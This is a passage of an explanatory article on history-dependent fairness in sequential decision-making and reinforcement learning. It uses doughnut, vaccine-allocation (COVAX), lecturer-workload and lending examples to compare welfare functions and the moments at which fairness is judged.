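# Fairness that depends on history: why agents that make decisions over time need memory

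## What does it mean for fairness to depend on history?

Computer systems often make decisions in long series, such as which applicant gets the next loan or which country gets the next shipment of vaccine. Whether they treat people fairly can depend on the whole series, not only on the latest decision. Researchers call this non-Markovian fairness. The name comes from the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who studied chains of events in which the odds of what comes next depend only on the present. Research on non-Markovian fairness belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and takes its measures of fairness from welfare economics.

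Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with doughnuts in *Remembering to Be Fair*. An adult hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children, A, B and C, who eat them on the spot. Suppose a neighbour looks in after the fifteenth doughnut. Each child may have had five, or A may have had all fifteen. The room looks the same either way, so the neighbour cannot tell who should get the next one, but someone who has watched from the start can. When the doughnuts are gone, the simplest test of fairness is to count how many each child received over the whole history and check whether the counts are equal.

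Vaccine planners have faced the same problem. COVAX, the international programme that shared out COVID-19 vaccines, wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took COVAX's past allocations as an input.

### Decisions as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent, the person or program making the choices, is in a state *s* and picks an action *a*. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) is a number that measures how good that step was. In the doughnut room the actions are "give to A", "give to B" and "give to C", and there is only one state because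 nothing visible changes. If the children wandered in and out, the state would have to record who is present, and the transition probabilities would include the chance that B is back in time for the next doughnut.

The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward at the first step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9, and a step after that 0.81. The discounted rewards of a run add up to its return:

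G = R(1) + γ·R(2) + γ²·R(3) + …

Here R(t) is the reward at step t. The model is Markovian because the probabilities and rewards at each step depend only on that step, not on how the process reached state *s*.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action from the current state. A non-Markovian policy may use the whole history of states and actions so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. It acts, observes what follows, and shifts towards the actions that have led to higher returns. A classical result shows that memory is unnecessary when there is a single reward function and the aim is to maximize the expected discounted return over an unending run, because some Markovian policy is always at least as good as any policy that uses the past.

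Alamdari and colleagues' multi-stakeholder Markov decision process changes one part of the model by giving a separate reward function, and so a separate return, to every person or group the decisions affect, whether or not they help make those decisions. In the doughnut room, A's reward is 1 when A gets a doughnut and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B and C. The mathematics is the same as in the older multi-objective decision process, where the rewards might represent a self-driving car's speed and comfort. But when the rewards belong to different people, there is no longer a single best policy. Child A does best under a policy that gives A every doughnut, while B and C prefer other policies.

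### Three welfare functions

Economists use a welfare function to combine the stakeholders' individual scores into one number, so that outcomes can be compared. The utilitarian function is the sum of the scores. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lowest score, so only the worst-off stakeholder counts. The Nash welfare, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, is the product of the scores. If each doughnut is worth one point, the three functions give the following values.

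| Allocation to A, B and C | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-8-8 | 24 | 8 | 512 |
| 6-8-10 | 24 | 6 | 480 |
| 7-7-7, with three in the bin | 21 | 7 | 343 |

The sum is 24 for both of the first two allocations, so a planner who maximises it has no reason to prefer the equal one. Maximising the sum can even favour gross inequality. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the sum ranks a policy that gives one user 10 and another 0 above a policy that gives both of them 4. The minimum and the Nash product are both higher for 8-8-8 than for 6-8-10, but they rank the last row differently. There, each child gets seven doughnuts and three go to waste. The minimum is higher than for 6-8-10, because the worst-off child has seven instead of six, but the Nash product is much lower.

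The Nash product also has a practical advantage, which Fan and colleagues use. Its ranking does not depend on the units used to measure each person's benefit. If A's doughnuts count double, the products for the first two rows become 1,024 and 960, so the rows stay in the same order, but the minimum is 8 in both and no longer separates them.

None of this settles which function is right. All three require that a doughnut be worth the same to each child, which might not hold if one child missed lunch, or at least that there be a sensible scale for comparing its worth to each of them. Alamdari and colleagues treat the choice of function as moral and political, to be made case by case with people who know the field, and their framework accepts any of the three.

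### Judging by history and acting on history

All three functions take the children's counts as input, and the counts are facts about the past, so the *assessment* of fairness depends on history. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Remembering to Be Fair*, a preliminary version of the work, that choosing a different finite set of states and actions cannot always remove this dependence. Suppose we measure unfairness between two recipients, X and Y, by the difference between their totals. If the series of doughnuts has no end, that difference can reach any whole number. But a function of the latest state, action and next state can take only finitely many values when the states and actions are finite in number, so it cannot match this measure.

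With only 24 doughnuts, a tally on a blackboard would solve the problem, because the state would then include the counts and the assessment would become Markovian. Whether fairness is non-Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described, and Alamdari and colleagues rely on this when they propose adding a memory to the state. The term is still useful as a warning to designers that a state can hold everything needed to predict the next step, such as who is in the room, but lack what is needed to judge the process.

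A fair agent sometimes needs to consult the history, but this does not follow from the fact that the assessment of fairness depends on history. If the lid of the box is open, the number of doughnuts left becomes part of the state. The adult can then use that number to decide who is next, giving to A when 24 are left, to B at 23, to C at 22, to A again at 21, and so on. Every child gets eight, and the adult does not have to remember anything. The assessment still depends on history, because the box would be just as empty if A had eaten all 24.

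With the lid shut, the adult needs a memory to guarantee an equal split. The room has only one state, so a Markovian policy gives each child a fixed probability of getting the next doughnut. An equal split is most likely when each probability is one third. There are about 282 billion orders in which 24 doughnuts can go to three children, and about 9.5 billion of them give eight to each, so this policy splits the doughnuts equally only about 3.4% of the time. An adult who remembers only who had the last doughnut can give them out in turn, which always produces an equal split.

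Whether the lottery is fair depends on what one scores. Over many afternoons each child averages eight doughnuts, so the lottery gets the highest possible score if the welfare function is applied to those averages. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, scored policies this way and proved that some Markovian policy, possibly randomised, is then always among the best. The alternative is to apply the welfare function to each afternoon separately and average the results. This is closer to how the children would see it, and Fan and colleagues showed that a policy without memory can then do much worse than one that keeps track of the past.

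Alamdari and colleagues allow fairness to be judged at the end of a process, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some condition holds. An overall score may combine judgements from many of these moments, so the best policy may need the history even when the current state shows how well everyone is doing now.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers had worked on history-dependent rewards for decades before anyone applied the idea to fairness. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered an agent that is rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. The state at delivery is the same with or without a request, so it doesn't determine the reward by itself. They wrote such rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "previously", "since" and "at some time in the past".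 Their algorithm added a label to each state that recorded the relevant part of the history. The reward is Markovian over these enlarged states, so the standard methods for finding a good policy apply.

Reward machines do a similar job with a simple automaton. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed them in 2018, and their 2020 paper, *Reward Machines*, also uses coffee as an example. Their machine for an office delivery has two states. The agent earns nothing in the first state, and the machine moves to the second once the agent has picked up the coffee. The agent then earns the reward when it arrives at the office. An agent that can see the states of both the building and the machine faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A reward machine has only finitely many states, so it cannot keep an endless doughnut tally, which requires counting without limit.

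The step from rewards to fairness was short for this group because Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith worked on both. They and Parand Alamdari were at the University of Toronto, and the fourth author, Elliot Creager, was at the University of Waterloo. All four also belonged to the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research. In December 2023 they presented the preliminary report, which consisted of definitions and theorems, at a workshop on fairness and time at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The full paper appeared at ICML, another such conference, in July 2024. It reworked the framework and added a learning algorithm and simulated experiments.

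Fairness in reinforcement learning was by then a field of its own, but most of it did not consider how people had been treated in the past. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) judged each choice separately. Under their definition, an algorithm may not favour one action over another unless the favoured action has a higher long-term discounted reward. They had hiring in mind, and wanted to stop firms from favouring a group of applicants who are no better than the rest. They proved that an algorithm which obeys the rule strictly can need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to come near the best policy. In the doughnut room, the rule would forbid taking turns if a doughnut brings the same reward whoever eats it. The three actions are then equally good at every step, so the adult must give them equal probability every time.

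Siddique and colleagues looked at totals instead, either discounted returns or long-run averages. Their measure, the generalised Gini welfare function, sorts the stakeholders from worst-off to best-off and gives the most weight to the worst-off. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the allocation 8-8-8 scores 8 and 6-8-10 scores about 7.3. The measure rewards equality in expected totals but leaves out how each total built up over time.

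Fan and colleagues came closest to the Toronto idea. They describe an AI assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members disagree about dessert, and observe that who got their favourite in previous weeks matters to this week's choice. Their learning algorithm keeps a running total of what each user has received and considers it when choosing an action. Alamdari and colleagues present their paper as the first to explore these concepts. This overstates the novelty of observing that a fair agent may need to look back, but the claim holds up better for the general theory, in which fairness can be any function of the history and the times at which it is judged can also be chosen.

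The field had also not agreed on what to measure. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) surveyed the field's definitions of fairness and found that they were highly inconsistent, that some were mutually exclusive, and that there was no structured method for choosing between them.

More recent work has taken up the historical view. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) credits the Toronto group with formally stating the problem and calls the older, single-moment approach "myopic". In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) extended the decision process to represent individuals and groups explicitly and measured fairness to both over time. They found that neither kind of fairness guaranteed the other. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*,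 Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) added each user's accumulated rewards to the state, which lets a policy make up for earlier inequality.

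## At which moments should the fairness of a process be judged?

Counting the doughnuts once they are gone tests the final split, but not how long each child waited. For some goods the wait matters a great deal. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a much simplified vaccine programme that has 80,000 doses to send to two countries, A and B, over four months. One schedule, which they describe as economical, sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B for two months. Another sends each country 10,000 doses a month. Both schedules give each country 40,000 doses, but under the economical one B has no vaccine until the third month, and some of its people may fall ill in the meantime.

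A third schedule sends 20,000 doses a month to A, B, B and A, in that order. The table gives the running totals for A and B at the end of each month, in thousands of doses. Each uneven schedule's name gives the order in which the countries receive their shipments.

| Month | AABB | Even split | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 20 and 0 |
| 2 | 40 and 0 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
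| 3 | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 | 20 and 40 |
| 4 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

Anyone who looks only at the last row will call all three schedules equally fair. To tell them apart, an assessor has to decide which earlier rows to look at and how to combine them.

### The fairness scheme

Alamdari and colleagues collect these decisions in what they call a fairness scheme, written ⟨U, W_ex, B⟩. It has three parts:

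- The status function U takes the history up to some step and returns one number for each stakeholder, which measures how well that stakeholder has fared so far. In the vaccine example it returns the running totals, so after three months of AABB it gives (40, 20).
- The filter B takes the same history and returns 1 if the assessor should judge fairness at that step and 0 if not.
- The extended aggregation function W_ex takes the list of statuses from all the steps that pass the filter and turns it into a single score. Higher scores are better.

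If h(t) is the history up to step t, and the filter picks the steps t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, the score of the whole history h is

F(h) = W_ex( U(h(t₁)), U(h(t₂)), …, U(h(tₖ)) )

Suppose the filter picks every month, and W_ex adds up the smaller of the two totals from each month. Then AABB scores 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, ABBA scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 80, and the even split scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. Such sums are comparable only between histories of equal length, because a longer programme has more months to add.

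A policy can produce many different histories, because its choices or their effects may be random. Its score is the expected score of the history it produces over T steps:

F_T(π) = E[ F(h) ]

This corresponds to scoring the doughnut lottery one afternoon at a time. A policy that tosses a coin between AABB and its mirror image, BBAA, therefore scores 60, although each country's average total is the same as under the even split. For a process that never ends, Alamdari and colleagues use the limit of the score as the history grows, if that limit exists. The sum of monthly minimums would usually grow without bound, so an endless programme needs a score such as an average or a discounted sum.

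### Four answers to the question of when

Long-term fairness is the score of only the final statuses. Periodic fairness, with period p, uses the statuses at steps p, 2p, 3p and so on. Anytime fairness uses the statuses at every step, so it is periodic fairness with p = 1. Under bounded fairness, the assessor judges whenever the history meets some condition, for instance each time the programme has delivered another million doses.

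Bounded fairness covers all the others, because the filter can express each of them. A filter that always equals 1 gives anytime fairness, and one that equals 1 when the number of steps so far is a multiple of p gives periodic fairness. Alamdari and colleagues obtain long-term fairness by keeping every step and choosing a W_ex that ignores all statuses but the last. A filter that equals 1 only at the final step also gives long-term fairness, provided the history shows which step is final, for example by recording that the doughnut box is empty.

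The time between reviews can change the verdict. If the assessor adds up the minimums every two months instead of every month, AABB scores 0 + 40 = 40, while the even split and ABBA both score 20 + 40 = 60. Under ABBA, the countries are level at the end of months two and four, so two-monthly reviews miss the imbalance in between. A planner who knew the review dates could take advantage of this. If reviews are three months apart, the only one comes after month three, and nobody checks the final totals.

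When supply is irregular, reviewing fairness after a set number of deliveries differs from reviewing it on set dates. If a factory closed for a month, a monthly review would score the same totals twice and so give extra weight to any imbalance in them. Reviewing after every 40,000 doses would avoid this double counting.

Judging a process at every step can set a standard that no process can meet. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives the example of a robot that distributes goods to a group of people and takes a while to finish each round. Halfway through a round, the robot may seem to be ignoring some of them. The paper suggests judging such a process at the end of each round. In the doughnut example, one child has a doughnut after the first step and the other two have none, so the product of the three counts is zero. If the overall score multiplies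 the products from every step, it will be zero whatever the adult does next, and a perfect rotation will score no better than giving every doughnut to A.

### Scoring each moment first

Adding up monthly minimums is an example of what Alamdari and colleagues call timepoint-first aggregation. An ordinary welfare function W, such as the minimum, first turns the statuses at each moment into one number. A temporal function then combines those numbers:

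W_ex(u₁, …, uₖ) = W_temporal( W(u₁), …, W(uₖ) )

The temporal function could return the last value, the mean, a discounted sum, or the worst value. Using the worst value applies Rawls's focus on the worst-off to moments as well as people. With the minimum as W and a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the three schedules score as follows.

| Temporal function | AABB | Even split | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
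| Last value | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Discounted sum | 45.4 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| Worst month | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The mean and the discounted sum rank the schedules in the same order as the plain sum did. The worst month gives AABB and ABBA the same score, although B waits twice as long for its first shipment under AABB. Running totals never fall, so the smaller total is always at its lowest in the first month, and the "worst month" score depends only on that month. The rule works better if W measures the gap between the countries. The largest gap is 40 under AABB, 20 under ABBA and zero under the even split, so all three schedules get different scores. The temporal function and the welfare function have to suit each other, because a pair that sounds reasonable can still leave out most of the history.

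### When a lead is reversed

Timepoint-first aggregation has a more basic limitation, which is that it cannot register whether the same country is ahead each time if its welfare function treats the countries alike. In a fourth schedule, ABAB, the countries alternate, and the running totals are 20 and 0, 20 and 20, 40 and 20, and finally 40 and 40. These differ from the totals of ABBA only in the third month, when A leads by 40 to 20 under ABAB and B leads by the same amount under ABBA. The welfare function gives those two months the same score. All the monthly scores are then the same for both schedules, so no temporal function can separate them, even though A is ahead twice and B never is under ABAB, while each country is ahead once under ABBA.

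A W could get round this by packing both totals into the digits of one long number, but that number would no longer measure how well things stood in any given month. This is presumably why Alamdari and colleagues call it "awkward" rather than impossible to recover who was treated unfairly.

Their alternative keeps track of each stakeholder separately. The unfairness of a history to stakeholder *i* at step t is that stakeholder's status minus the mean status of everyone at that step:

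unfairness_i(h, t) = U(h(t))_i − mean( U(h(t)) )

The name is a little misleading, because a positive number means the stakeholder is better off than average. With the doughnuts split 6-8-10, the values are −2 for the child with six and +2 for the child with ten. The overall unfairness to a stakeholder is the sum of their values over all steps. With two countries, B's values are always A's with the sign changed, so the table lists only A's.

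| Schedule | Unfairness to A in months 1 to 4 | Overall unfairness to A | Sum of monthly minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 10, 20, 10, 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Even split | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ABBA | 10, 0, −10, 0 | 0 | 80 |
| ABAB | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 20 | 80 |

Alamdari and colleagues suggest calculating a single score by squaring each stakeholder's overall unfairness, adding the squares and putting a minus sign in front. AABB then scores −3,200 and ABAB scores −800. The even split and ABBA both score zero, the best possible result. ABBA's +10 and −10 cancel only because the assessor adds the monthly values before squaring. If the assessor squared each month's value first, both would count as 100, and ABBA would score the same as ABAB again.

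So the two measures give different answers about whether ABBA is as fair as an even split. For vaccines, the monthly minimum gives the more plausible answer, because B's lead in the third month comes too late for anyone in B who died in the first. A's early lead is also worth more than B's later one, because a sensible health ministry gives its first doses to the people most at risk, such as nurses and the elderly.

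A small change to U captures the second of these points. Suppose the first 20,000 doses in a country are worth two points for every month they are available, and the next 20,000 are worth one. Under ABBA, country A collects 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 points and B collects 0 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, while under the even split each collects 8.5. The overall unfairness is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the measure no longer treats ABBA as perfect, as it did when every dose counted equally.

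The cancellation is desirable for goods that can make up for an earlier loss. If one child goes first today and the other goes first tomorrow, most people would say they are even. The monthly minimum also has a fault, since it gives ABAB the same score as ABBA even though ABAB gives A the early shipment both times. An assessor can use both measures, because W_ex receives the whole list of statuses. Subtracting the size of A's overall lead from the sum of monthly minimums gives 100 for the even split, 80 for ABBA, 60 for ABAB and 20 for AABB, which is a sensible ranking.

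Overall unfairness should not be used alone. It compares stakeholders only with one another, so a programme that distributed none of its 80,000 doses would also score zero, the best possible score.

### Each person at each time

Klassen and colleagues apply the same framework to the wider problem of an AI system serving people whose values conflict. A single decision may satisfy only some of them, but over many decisions the system can reflect each person's values at different times. Klassen and colleagues call this temporal pluralism. The simplest version would satisfy each person a fair fraction of the time. They point out that this may not be enough, because some periods can matter more than others and the system may have to plan ahead to satisfy someone later.

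Klassen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books restaurants for five friends who often eat together and like different food. U gives the number of times each friend has been to a restaurant of the type they prefer. B equals 1, marking a review, each time the group has visited another ten restaurants. W_ex is the product of the counts from all the reviews, which treats each friend at each review as a separate individual. Five friends and two reviews therefore make ten individuals.

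Suppose each of the five friends has a different favourite cuisine. An assistant that books each cuisine twice in every ten dinners gives everyone a count of 2 at the first review and 4 at the second, so its score is 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. Another assistant has counts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 at the first review and 4 each at the second. Its uneven start lowers its score to 18 × 1,024 = 18,432, although everyone ends with the same count. If the first ten dinners leave out one friend's favourite, the score is zero whatever the assistant books later, which is a strong penalty for making a friend wait until the eleventh dinner.

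Treating each person at each time as an individual does not solve the problem of reversed leads. The restaurant score is a product, and its factors can be multiplied in any order, so we can multiply the five counts at each review first and then multiply the results. The score is therefore timepoint-first, and it stays the same if two friends swap their counts at one review.

In a footnote, Klassen and colleagues mention that one could combine each person's results over time first and then combine across people. For the vaccine schedules, adding up each country's running totals over the four months gives 140 for A and 60 for B under AABB, 100 each under both the even split and ABBA, and 120 and 80 under ABAB. Taking the minimum across countries then gives 60 for AABB, 100 for both the even split and ABBA, and 80 for ABAB. ABBA now ties with the even split and beats ABAB, as it did under overall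 unfairness. The results match because a country's overall unfairness is its sum over time minus the average of all the countries' sums. Whether a later advantage can make up for an earlier disadvantage therefore depends largely on whether one combines across time or across people first.

### COVAX and the aim of equal progress

COVAX faced these choices with real vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. According to the programme's own documents, it did aim for equal progress, subject to conditions.

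WHO (2020) published the allocation rules in September, before there was a vaccine to allocate. Each country would first receive enough doses for 3% of its population, which would cover health and care workers in most places, and then further batches until it reached 20%. Ideally, no country would start on its next batch until all of them had received the current one. If some countries could not yet take their doses, others could move ahead, and those left behind would later receive doses faster "until they catch up". In November, COVAX (2020) promised "the same coverage at the same time where possible" in an explainer for governments. In December, Cernuschi (2020) presented the aims for this phase on behalf of WHO in *COVAC Facility Policy and allocation*. These included providing doses for the same proportion of each population over time and keeping the gap between the first and last countries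 to receive any as short as possible.

In the fairness scheme, the stakeholders were countries and the status was the share of the population that COVAX doses could cover. The milestones of 3% and 20% worked much like the filter in bounded fairness, because they depended on how far the rollout had got rather than on the date. The rule of equal progress applied only up to 20%. Beyond that, if vaccine was very scarce, COVAX planned to supply doses faster to countries where the virus was a greater threat or health systems were weaker. It expected this to delay other countries by weeks, not months.

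The planners also had good reason not to insist on equality at every moment. The first large round covered 5.52% of the population in the average country, according to the taskforce report reproduced in *COVAX* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2021). Nauru, a Pacific island state with fewer than 11,000 people, got 7,200 doses, enough to give two doses to a third of them. WHO's rules allowed larger shipments to small states because many tiny deliveries would have cost too much. Anyone reviewing the process after that one round would have found Nauru far ahead of everyone else, although its shipment was less than a thirtieth of one per cent of the doses in the round.

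### What to count, and for whom

U could be a number of doses, a discounted return or a measure of how much each stakeholder envies the others. Klassen and colleagues add that it could reflect preferences about order, such as wanting dessert after the main course. The formalism doesn't determine which of these is right, so people have to choose, as they do with the welfare function. COVAX shows that this choice can matter a great deal.

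One problem was whether to count the doses a country had been allocated or only those delivered. When the taskforce prepared the first large round in February 2021, it took into account the coverage that 18 participants would get from an earlier allocation of Pfizer vaccine, though COVAX had not yet shipped any of those doses. The gap between allocation and delivery could be large and could last. Yoo, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*, found that COVAX had distributed only 61% of the doses it had allocated by 23 January 2022. The Comoros had been allocated about 250,000 doses but had received 12,000. Its status was therefore 29 doses for every 100 people if allocated doses counted, and just over one if only delivered doses did.

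A bigger problem was whether to count vaccine from other sources. Gavi's *Allocation Round 3* (2021) lists 539,370 Pfizer doses for the United Kingdom and 19,890 for Botswana, which the newspaper Dawn reported had not started its vaccination drive. Yet the split was almost proportional to population, at about 0.80 doses per 100 people in the United Kingdom and 0.85 in Botswana. Botswana was even ahead if one added the AstraZeneca doses that COVAX had allocated to it in the previous round. The algorithm took COVAX's own past allocations into account, but not the vaccines that rich countries had bought directly from manufacturers.

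Later that year, Gavi's *Annex B* (2021), a paper for its board, explained that Gavi had set up the mechanism before any country had begun vaccinating, when no one knew how many countries would manage to make their own deals. Gavi now proposed to consider each country's total coverage. In October, COVAX distributed vaccine this way for the first time, sending about 75 million doses exclusively to 49 of the countries with the least coverage (Guarascio, 2021). A Ugandan immunisation official welcomed the new method but said that COVAX should have used it from the start. In WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access*, the independent group that checked COVAX's allocations also supported the change because it accounted for "all sources of vaccines".

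The aim of equal progress had stayed much the same, but the status function had changed, and this was enough to make an allocation that had looked proportional look badly skewed. In WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021), the same group noted that by December 2021 it had approved allocations of 730 million doses, while people worldwide had received roughly 8 billion. A measure limited to COVAX's own doses therefore covered less than a tenth of the process it was supposed to make fair. Looking back, Yoo and colleagues found that COVAX's doses had benefited poorer countries more than richer ones, once they allowed for who had paid, but had not been enough to reverse the inequality in vaccine supplies as a whole.

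The choice of stakeholders is just as open. COVAX shared vaccine out among countries and left each government to decide who got it. Refugees and asylum seekers could easily miss out, because a government might not count them as its own. COVAX set aside 5% of its doses for them and others in the same position, which in effect made them stakeholders in their own right. But by the end of August 2021, Gavi had received only four applications for these doses, and the committee in charge had approved one.

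Health workers could also have been chosen as the stakeholders. WHO's allocation group cited figures from 119 countries which suggest that two in five health and care workers had been vaccinated by September 2021. In the African region fewer than one in ten were fully vaccinated, compared with four in five in a group of 22 mostly rich countries. An assessor who treated each country as one stakeholder would see a gap in national coverage but would miss that many nurses, who were among the first in line under WHO's own plan, were still waiting while other countries had moved on to booster shots.

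## When does fairness at each step conflict with fairness in the long run?

A rule that treats people fairly in every round can still leave them with very unequal totals. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who share a cake and a doughnut, one item each. The doughnut is worth 0.5 to either of them, while the cake is worth 0.3 to Bob and 0.2 to Alice.

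Suppose a fresh cake and doughnut arrive in each of ten rounds, and the person sharing them out always chooses the split in which the worse-off person does best in that round. If Alice gets the doughnut, Bob is worse off, with 0.3. If Bob gets it, Alice is worse off, with 0.2. So Alice gets the doughnut, and because every round is the same, she gets it every time. After ten rounds she has 5.0 and Bob has 3.0.

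Now suppose Alice gets the doughnut in six rounds and Bob in four. Alice's total is 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8, and Bob's is 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.8. The totals are equal, but in the four rounds when Bob gets the doughnut, the worse-off person receives 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the two totals add up to 7.6 instead of 8.0.

| Doughnuts to Alice | Alice's total | Bob's total | Sum of totals | Product of totals | Sum of the rounds' minimums |
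|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 15.00 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 15.04 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 14.44 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 14.00 | 2.5 |

Nobody has to plan ahead to reach the equal split. It is enough to keep running totals and, in each round, to choose the option that makes the lower total as high as possible. The doughnut then goes to Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob and Alice, after which both have 1.9 and the cycle can start again. (The fourth round is a tie, but either choice leads to 1.9 each after the fifth.)

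How serious the conflict is depends on the welfare function. With the sum there is no conflict, because adding across people and then rounds gives the same total as adding in the other order. The Nash product is higher in any single round if Alice gets the doughnut, since 0.5 × 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.5. For the ten-round totals, it is highest if she gets nine of the ten doughnuts, so the per-round and long-run choices are almost the same. Only the minimum produces a large gap between them.

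Helping the worse-off person in each round guarantees everyone a total of at least the sum of the rounds' minimums, which is 3.0 if Alice gets every doughnut. But the rule doesn't prevent the same person from getting the minimum in every round.

Fairness at each step can conflict with fairness in the long run for three main reasons. Some goods can't be divided, or can go to only one person at a time. Making up for past treatment looks unfair while it is happening. And some decisions change the people they affect, so treating people equally now can widen the gap between them later.

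### Goods that do not divide evenly

Suppose the doughnut could be cut, and in every round Bob got a fifth of it along with the cake while Alice got the rest. If a fifth of a doughnut is worth a fifth as much as a whole one, each of them gets 0.4 per round. After ten rounds they have 4.0 each, which is better than 3.8, and the sum is still 8.0. The conflict in the original example therefore arises only because the goods can't be divided.

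Strict equality at every step can also be wasteful when goods can't be divided. If one doughnut arrives each day for three children, the only way to treat them equally on any one day is to throw it away. If they take turns instead, each child will have had one doughnut after three days.

Making each step longer often removes this kind of conflict. It did in Klassen and colleagues' example, where a delivery robot could not reach everyone at once. If people cannot wait that long, a looser standard of fairness at each step may still be achievable, and fair division researchers have worked out how much looser it has to be.

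### Making up for the past

Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give the example of two university lecturers. Over the past four semesters the first lecturer taught 8.5 courses and the second taught 3.5. There are three courses to assign this semester. Torres and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, score an assignment as

F = 1 − (largest load − smallest load) / (total number of courses)

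so that 1 is perfectly equal and 0 means that one lecturer does everything. They calculate the score once for the new semester alone and once for all five semesters together.

| Courses for the first and second lecturer | Score for this semester | Score for all five semesters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The assignment that most reduces the imbalance gets the worst possible score for this semester alone. If the second lecturer takes all three courses now and 2.5 of the three next semester, both will have taught nine, and equal splits will be fair on either measure from then on. If the university instead splits the courses equally from now on, the first lecturer will always have taught five more. The long-run score still rises, to about 0.88 after ten semesters of equal splits, but only because the five-course gap becomes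 a smaller share of the total.

Compensation can also come in advance. Torres and colleagues consider two new lecturers with no history who share two courses a semester for four semesters. The first lecturer will be on sabbatical for the last two semesters. A scheduler that looks at one semester at a time splits the courses equally in the first two semesters, then has to give the rest to the second lecturer, who teaches six in total while the first teaches two. A scheduler that plans ahead gives the first lecturer all the courses before the sabbatical. Each lecturer then teaches four in total, although in every semester one of them teaches both courses. The planned schedule also makes better use of the first lecturer, who is the better teacher.

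Correcting past imbalances can be inefficient. In one delivery problem, four vehicles had already traveled 37, 45, 154 and 203 units of distance. The most efficient new routes totaled 74 units, and routes of nearly equal length totaled 112. Routes that took account of the past sent the two vehicles that had traveled least on long trips and the other two on very short ones. They totaled about 151 units, twice the efficient distance. They narrowed the gap between the most-used and least-used vehicles from 166 units to 97, while the equal routes would have widened it slightly.

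A larger test gave a more favourable result. Forty agents had to share forty tasks in each of six rounds, and four of the agents had far higher past costs than the rest. Minimising the highest cost in each round lowered these four agents' average from 98 to 87 over the six rounds. Minimising the highest cost with the past included lowered it to 51, and the overall cost was slightly lower than under round-by-round fairness. The history-aware method can do this because it protects only the four agents who need it, and in every round another agent got one of the highest-cost tasks.

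Torres and colleagues set aside the reasons for the original imbalance, but those reasons matter. If the second lecturer taught less because of parental leave, or the first was paid for the extra courses, there may be nothing to make up for.

### When decisions change people

In the examples so far, a choice in one round doesn't affect what people need or can do in the next. A lending decision can, because borrowers become better prospects if they repay and worse ones if they default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of this to show that a rule meant to protect a disadvantaged group can harm it.

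In their model a bank decides whom to lend to on the basis of a credit score. The average score of a group changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores x, π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for those who borrow. Liu and colleagues compared a bank that simply maximises profit with one that must also meet a fairness rule. Under demographic parity, the bank has to lend to the same share of each group. Under equality of opportunity, it has to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay.

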